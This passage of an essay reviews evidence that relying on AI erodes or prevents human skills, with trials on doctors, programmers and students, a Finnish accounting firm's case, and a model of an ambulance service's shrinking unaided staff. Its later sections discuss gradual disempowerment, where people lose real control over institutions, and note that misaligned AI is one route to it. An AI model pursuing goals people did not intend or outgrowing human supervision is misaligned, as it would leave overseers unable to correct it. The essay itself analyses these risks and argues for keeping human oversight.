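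A Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), fits this reading. It tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with GI Genius, a similar system. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and then fell to 36.3%, but once adjusted for the mix of patients, their final rate was no better than their first.

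For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, which excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, though the two studies counted different things. The Norwegian study also lacked a comparison group, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect may fade once AI is removed permanently. That would be reassuring about the doctors' skill, but patients examined on days without AI could still get a worse examination.

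### Programmers and school students

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers have given learners access to it at random. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial run at the AI company Anthropic. Fifty-two software engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python programming library none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

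The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but the difference is statistically significant either way. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

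| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

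This result concerns never-skilling. The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI, so the whole gap comes from the other twelve. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

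*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial with nearly 1,000 students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with an open chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints and withheld answers, and some without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that the open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. Neither gain carried over to a later exam without AI, where students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and students who had used the tutor scored about the same as them.

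Some declines in performance appear too quickly to be losses of skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Liu and colleagues think people had come to expect immediate answers, which could in time keep them from practising enough to learn.

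The longest study of students reaches a similar result but has a weaker design. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that Strömberg and colleagues used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. They estimate that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered closed-book exam scores, with longer-run losses on entrance exams. The study did not assign AI use at random, so the students who adopted it may have differed from the rest.

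### Gains that outlast the AI

Other people have learned from AI and kept at least part of what they learned. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose firm introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. When the software unexpectedly went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they had it.

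Agents get faster with experience anyway, so comparing them only with their own past would prove little. Because the assistant was introduced in stages, researchers could also compare them with agents who didn't have it yet. The technology was early, as Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026) dates it to autumn 2020 and describes it as based on GPT-3. Agents were free to ignore its suggestions.

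Contractor and Reyes also found gains with an ordinary chatbot. In spring 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed some of them to use AI, nearly always ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance by the usual threshold. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Some students broke the rules on the first test, which may explain about a fifth of the initial gain, but nobody did so on the second.

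Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student up about eight places in a class of a hundred. The harmful results are therefore not typical of experiments on learning, although many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students over three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including tutors that asked questions, practice exams and role-plays with simulated clients. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools at once and which waited a term, then compared exam results with those from earlier years. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32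 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

This is good evidence that AI can improve learning over a whole term. The trial did not test what happens when students use a chatbot however they like, which those in the waiting classes could presumably do already. The courses were mostly applied science and mathematics, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked.

### Accepting a wrong answer

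In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) compared how well management consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with and without GPT-4, in a trial of 758 people. They chose one business problem so that GPT-4 would produce a convincing wrong answer. About 84% of those working without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70% of those using it. The reported gap was 19 percentage points, so the AI users' success rate was more than a fifth lower. The trial is often cited in discussions of deskilling, but it didn't measure whether using AI weakened what the consultants could do without it.

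The consultants had access to the AI throughout, and this result doesn't include a later test without it, so they may have been just as able as their colleagues to solve the problem alone. Their mistake was automation bias, which needs a different remedy from a lack of skill. Extra practice may do little for a consultant who has the skill but doesn't use it. But an engineer who never learned to find errors in Trio code can't check the assistant's work, however suspicious they are.

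### Does it matter who does the thinking?

The studies differ in the AI they tested, in what they compared and in when they took the machine away.

| Study | AI tested | Comparison | When people worked without AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | ENDO-AID, late 2021 | Same doctors, before and after | Days with AI off | Lower |
| Pedersen and colleagues | GI Genius, 2021–2025 | Same doctors, before and after | After removal | No clear change |
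| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | Random groups | Minutes later | Lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | Random groups | Later exam | Lower with chatbot, level with tutor |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | GPT-3-based, from 2020 | Staged introduction | Outages | Still above old level |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly GPT-4o, 2025 | Random groups | Same day and a week later | Higher |
| Li and colleagues | Instructors' tools, 2025–2026 | Random classes | Course exams | Higher |
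| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 | Random groups | Not tested | None |

Both sides include randomised trials and studies of GPT-4o, so neither weak designs nor the choice of model can explain the split. The most likely explanation is that people learn when they still do the thinking and get feedback on it, but not when the AI does the thinking for them. The school trial offers the best support, because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to two versions of the same model and only the version that gave answers did harm. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had the AI write for them handed in better essays at first but had lost that advantage a week later. The support agents fit this explanation less well, because the AI often proposed their replies, but they still had to decide whether to send them and then saw how customers responded.

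This is still a hypothesis. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that researchers have randomly assigned tools and types of feedback, but not how much thinking people do. The people who choose to ask for explanations may already be more able or motivated. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, illustrates the difficulty. Signs of AI-style practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to elite contest teams. The elite programmers may use AI differently, or they may improve however they practise.

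More effort isn't always better, either. Fan describes a trial with 329 students in which those who got only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those who were told what to fix. Existing knowledge may matter too. In a trial by Autor and colleagues that Contractor and Reyes cite, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In customer support, by contrast, novices gained most while using the AI. Perhaps senior lawyers can learn from a draft because they can see what is wrong with it.

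Most of these experiments used chatbots that only responded to users' questions. Current AI agents can carry out a long programming task from a single instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using these agents, because they no longer have to work out what to ask.

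## Can many small delegations leave people unable to take control back?

An organisation can usually cope with one auditor or programmer who has lost a skill, because a colleague still has it. It is in more trouble if everyone has handed over the same task, and that can happen without anyone making a foolish decision. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each person who hands a task to a machine has a good reason to do so.
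2. Skills that people stop using fade, and newcomers never learn them.
3. People need much of the skill of doing a task to judge whether a machine has done it well.
4. Many people hand over the same tasks at about the same time, and employers then close the training posts and throw out the manual procedures.
5. So people keep the right to take the task back but lose the ability.

### The accountants who lost their software

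The fullest example comes from a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 staff. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added more interviews. Part of the firm's work was tracking how fast its clients' buildings, machines and cars lost value. This is difficult in Finland because a company may write off an asset at one rate in its accounts and at another for tax. Someone has to track the difference, and a mismatch that builds up for years is hard to trace.

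In 2008 the firm adopted a program for this. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures and produced a report laid out like the tax form. It was so reliable that queries from the tax office almost stopped. The firm took some precautions. The program could show how it had calculated the figures, and one accountant, the "key user", took courses and told the others about rule changes. But the others seldom looked at the explanations, and one recalled not paying attention during the training because the software already handled the rules.

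In 2015 senior managers replaced the program because they wanted a single accounting system. The new system had no function for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the differences in depreciation, a step the old program had done automatically. One accountant said they "kind of did not even know" about it.

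The firm paid the program's maker to reconstruct the missing figures. The accountants looked up old clients in an offline copy of the program and took its spreadsheets apart to see how it had reached its results. They studied the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. Managers ran workshops on example cases and made Chamber of Commerce courses compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly recovering, and the firm later automated some of the repetitive steps again.

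Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss to two vicious circles. An accountant who relies on the program pays less attention to the work and gets worse at it, which makes the work harder and the program more attractive. Meanwhile, the firm gets faster service with no visible errors, so its managers see no reason to require training, and the accountants pay even less attention.

The evidence is weaker than the story suggests. The researchers interviewed 16 people, but only four had experienced the loss themselves, and all of them described it from memory. Nobody tested their skills before or after. At least one had never done the work by hand, so her difficulty came from never having learned the skill, not from losing it. The 2018 paper says the firm had used the program for over a decade, but the later paper, which gives a fuller timeline, says seven years. The program worked throughout,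 and the trouble came from withdrawing it, so the case is evidence about how hard it can be to take control back, not about the dangers of leaving a machine in charge.

### How well the premises hold

The case supports the claim that each handoff is reasonable. The program saved time, cut errors and made the job more pleasant, and the accountants pleaded with managers to build the same functions into the new system. But people can weigh only the drawbacks they can see. Nobody who chose the program in 2008 was thinking about what would happen if the firm withdrew it, and the accountants who joined later had no say in the choice.

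Whether unused skills disappear depends on the skill. Casner's pilots could still handle the controls but struggled to navigate, and the studies of experienced doctors have mixed results. The evidence of harm is stronger for newcomers, since learners in the coding and school trials who let AI do the work for them learned less.

People can sometimes judge work they couldn't do themselves. Anyone can see that a bridge has fallen down, and checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. The claim that judging work takes the skill of doing it is more convincing where mistakes take years to show and no simple check exists. The accountants' reports looked fine until outsiders compared the figures, and people can hardly notice a missing step if they never knew it was part of the job.

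The claim about many people giving up a skill at once has the least evidence, and it was false in the accounting case. The program's maker still understood depreciation, the Chamber of Commerce still taught it, and some of the firm's managers had done it by hand, so the firm could recover in about two years. If every accounting firm had bought the same program and the courses had closed, the maker would have been the only source of help and could have charged a high price for it. A two-year delay is also tolerable for tax returns, but it would not be for a power grid.

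### A department where nobody forgets anything

Suppose an ambulance service has 20 dispatchers who can all work without AI, and needs 8 of them to keep running if the AI fails. Each year 10% of the dispatchers leave, and the service replaces them with people trained only with AI. None of the original 20 loses any skill. After *n* years the number who can work unaided is 20 × 0.9ⁿ, which is about 12 after five years and 8.6 after eight. After nine years it is 7.7, which is too few to keep the service running if the AI fails.

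These figures illustrate Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators. The department still has 20 staff, and the service may be better than ever while the AI works, so nothing prompts a manager to count how many of them can work without it. Little training is needed if it starts early. Once only 8 staff can work unaided, the department loses 0.8 of them a year, so training four people every five years would keep the number at 8. By year fifteen only about four are left, and they would have to train at least four more while doing their own jobs.

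Eight is also an optimistic target, because it assumes that every skilled dispatcher would be available when the system failed. If a third were asleep, ill or on holiday, the service would need to employ 12 skilled dispatchers, and the number would fall below that in year five.

### From one workplace to a whole society

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025; conference version titled *Position*) argues that even small, steady improvements in AI could undermine people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without any AI system seizing power. People influence institutions by voting and buying, but also because institutions cannot run without them. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and that reason weakens if AI does their work.

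This is a loss of bargaining power, which can happen without any loss of skill. Dockers who still know how to unload a ship gain little from a strike if the cranes are automated. But the two losses would make each other worse, because people who had lost both couldn't insist on taking work back or do it if they got it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commentary posted online, argues that the convincing versions of this scenario either depend on misaligned AI (AI that doesn't pursue what people want from it) or end with a few people holding power. If wages vanished, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would see their disempowerment coming. Because the process would be slow, people could deal with problems as they appeared.

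This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it isn't much comfort to people who own little. The confidence that people can deal with problems as they appear also seems misplaced for skills. The accountants' loss of skill went unnoticed for years, and was discovered only because somebody switched the program off. People can also keep formal power after they lose real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. English kings did notice they were losing control, though, since they lost much of it in a civil war and a revolution.

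Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios leave out open conflict of this kind. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, although societies facing disruptive technology have usually argued, organised and resisted. There is already some resistance to AI. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community. But people welcome many of the handoffs that deprive them of practice. At the accounting firm, the accountants objected to losing the automation. People seem more likely to resist over jobs and electricity bills than over software that saves them an hour of tedious work.

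### Does agreeing to each step mean agreeing to the result?

If every accountant and dispatcher freely agreed to each handoff, then on one view they have no complaint about where they end up, because they could have stopped at any point. Adults may give up skills they don't value, as most families did when they gradually stopped making their own clothes. A government that overrode harmless private choices because it disliked their combined effect would soon be interfering in nearly everything.

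On the other view, people can consent only to a choice that someone has put to them. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn gave the example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, in New York State. It closed after travellers chose to drive or fly on most trips, although it was the one service they could count on in bad weather. Each traveller had decided how to make a particular journey, but nobody had asked them what they would pay to keep the railway in reserve. People may also want to keep unaided skills in reserve, but a firm that looks only at today's work will let those skills fade.

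The second view seems right where other people depend on the skill. The accounting firm's clients risked wrong tax returns without agreeing to it. This doesn't make the result bad, and Ithaca may have been better off without its trains. But someone should decide how many dispatchers need to be able to work unaided, instead of finding out during a failure.

Small steps also complicate a distinction that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, drew in November 2026. Axios had reported that some people at the company thought AI could eventually take over decisions that humans now make. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society, which he rejects, from AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car, designing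 a cancer drug or writing software.

Handing over driving probably wouldn't lead to government by AI, because a country where nobody can drive can still elect a parliament and change its traffic laws. But much of governing consists of tasks such as drafting a regulation, estimating what a tax will raise or deciding which benefit claims to investigate. AI could do each of these from start to finish, with an official signing the result. If officials could no longer tell a good draft from a bad one, they would keep their authority while the AI in effect made the decisions, even though nobody had chosen to be governed by it.

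Amodei accepts limits on delegating some tasks, such as building the next generation of AI. He wants people to keep meaningful supervision over that work, because AI's abilities could otherwise grow faster than people can control or adapt to. A similar argument applies to the tasks by which people check and correct their governments. Democratic processes give people the right to change course, but people also need to know what has gone wrong. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Most voters already don't understand finance and rely on experts who do.

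### Why the loss might not matter

Appiah's essay in *The Atlantic* makes the best case for accepting most of these losses. He thinks deskilling is usually benign in the long run. Some skills disappear because they are no longer needed, as with Morse telegraphy, and some losses open a field to people who had been shut out. He is most worried about what he calls constitutive de-skilling, the erosion of judgment, imagination and empathy, which is close to Vallor's moral deskilling. Rinta-Kahila also accepts a good deal of loss. He told iTnews, in *AI and skillsets*, that "the train has gone" and that the question is which skills people should keep, with pilots' skills as one example. These points narrow the argument, but it still applies to work that people may have to take back or whose results they have to judge.

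Even there, a few specialists may be enough. Hardly anyone can repair a lift, and people ride in lifts without worrying because a small trade keeps the knowledge. The dispatchers needed only 8 of 20. But the accounting firm's specialist, the key user, left just when the others needed help. Specialists also need regular work to stay in practice, and there must be enough of them for the worst failures. If a system used by many hospitals fails everywhere at once, they can't all borrow the same three experts.

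AI may also help people supervise AI. A second system could check the first and explain its mistakes in plain language, and the trial by Li and colleagues suggests that well-designed AI tools could help people relearn a skill. This may prove to be the strongest objection, because the help should improve as the systems do. But people would still need some knowledge of their own, because systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and when two systems give different answers, somebody has to decide which is right. People also have to use the help, and the accountants rarely looked at their program's explanations of its reasoning.

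Finally, governing a system takes different skills from doing its work. Health ministers and heads of airlines need to ask good questions, weigh conflicting advice and know whom to trust, but they needn't be able to perform surgery or fly a plane. At the accounting firm, the head of the unit asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, and he or she answered that they came from the program's report. The question exposed the problem, but the head of the unit was highly proficient in this kind of accounting, which helped her see what was wrong with the answer. A minister without such knowledge relies on advisers who have it, and this fails if those advisers learned everything they know from the system they are meant to judge.

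### What would keep the ability alive, and who would pay?

The simplest remedy is regular practice without the machine, but the evidence for it is only indirect. The accountants regained their skills by doing the work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say that how to manage skill erosion is a question for future research. How people practise probably matters too. Routine fault training made no visible difference to Casner's pilots, so the ambulance service should probably vary its drills.

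Software could also return control at irregular intervals, as Carr suggests. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported in 1996 that people who got ten minutes of manual control partway through a simulated flight session caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. Their result concerns attention over an hour or so and doesn't show whether the practice preserves skill over years. Handing back control without warning would be reckless in a real emergency, but the ambulance service could hide the AI's suggestion on a random sample of routine calls and show it after the dispatcher had decided. The service could then track how well dispatchers perform unaided, which the accounting firm never did for its staff.

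The time needed is modest, at roughly 4% of the department's working time. Eight dispatchers each working unaided for one day a month would use 96 working days a year. Training 0.8 people a year would use about 90 more, if each trainee needed six months. A public ambulance service might accept this, but a firm will be tempted to stop if its competitors don't do the same. The accounting manager in the Rinta-Kahila study valued the knowledge his team had regained, but said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was "the way to go".

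A legal duty would put the same cost on every competitor, as simulator training rules do for airlines. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring, credit and emergency dispatch from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

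Neither article requires a test of whether the overseers could do the work unaided, or sets how many such people an organisation needs. The ambulance service could probably comply in year fifteen with a stop button, a training course and four dispatchers who could work without the AI. A stricter rule would require the service to switch off the AI in a yearly drill and show that eight people on duty could still get ambulances to the right addresses.
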